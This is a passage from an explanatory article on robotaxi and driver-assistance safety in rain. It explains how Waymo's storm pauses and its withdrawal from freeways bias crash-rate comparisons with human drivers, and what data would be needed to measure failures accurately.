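Operators also take their cars off the road in the worst weather. After the one-day stoppage of 18 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time ahead of forecast storms and coastal flooding. The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the Los Angeles Times reported. Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May, according to Infobae.

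These pauses are sensible, but they bias the comparison with human drivers. Suppose 5% of a city's wet-weather driving takes place in violent storms, where people crash five times as often as in ordinary rain. The human crash rate across all wet driving is then 1.2 times the rate in ordinary rain. A fleet that is as safe as humans in ordinary rain and stays in the depot during storms will appear 17% safer "in rain". Researchers can avoid this by counting human crashes only on the same streets and during the hours when the fleet was running.

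Keeping robotaxis off the road in a storm deserves credit as a safety measure for the service as a whole, since parked cars don't hit anyone. But it doesn't show how well the cars see in a storm, and some of the stranded passengers will make the trip with a human driver, who may crash instead. The bias also grows as operators become more careful. On 18 November some Waymos drove through the morning's downpours, and the city learned how they behaved, but the pause on the 23rd started before the expected storms.

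Changes to the service that have little to do with weather also affect the crash record. On 17 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then stopped using freeways in every state. While it stays off them, its cars will encounter much less high-speed spray, so a fall in wet-weather crashes might be due to driving on slower roads rather than to better detection.

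Near misses mostly go unrecorded outside the company. If a car detects a pedestrian late in the rain and stops half a metre from her, no crash report follows, although the event is almost as informative as a collision. The public learned of cars stalling in Austin's floods because somebody filmed them, and videos also drew attention to the stranded cars in San Francisco. The same fault on an empty road at night might never become public. Even reports of serious events can take months. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024.

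The withdrawal bias is smaller for driver assistance, because drivers take ordinary cars out in all weather. An insurer could compare pedestrian injury claims for the same model with and without automatic emergency braking, separately for wet and dry days. If the system cut claims by 30% on dry days and 10% on wet ones, rain would be a likely cause of the difference. The insurer would still have to separate the effect of poor vision from that of longer stopping distances, and the effect of rain from that of darkness.

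Field records are much better for finding kinds of failure than for measuring how often they happen. One car that ended up in a creek showed that software can detect a flood and still drive into it, and testers can add that case to their lists. To estimate how often cars fail to detect pedestrians in heavy rain, testers would need operators to publish the distance driven in each band of rainfall, the hours of every weather pause, and the number of late detections, emergency stops and crashes.
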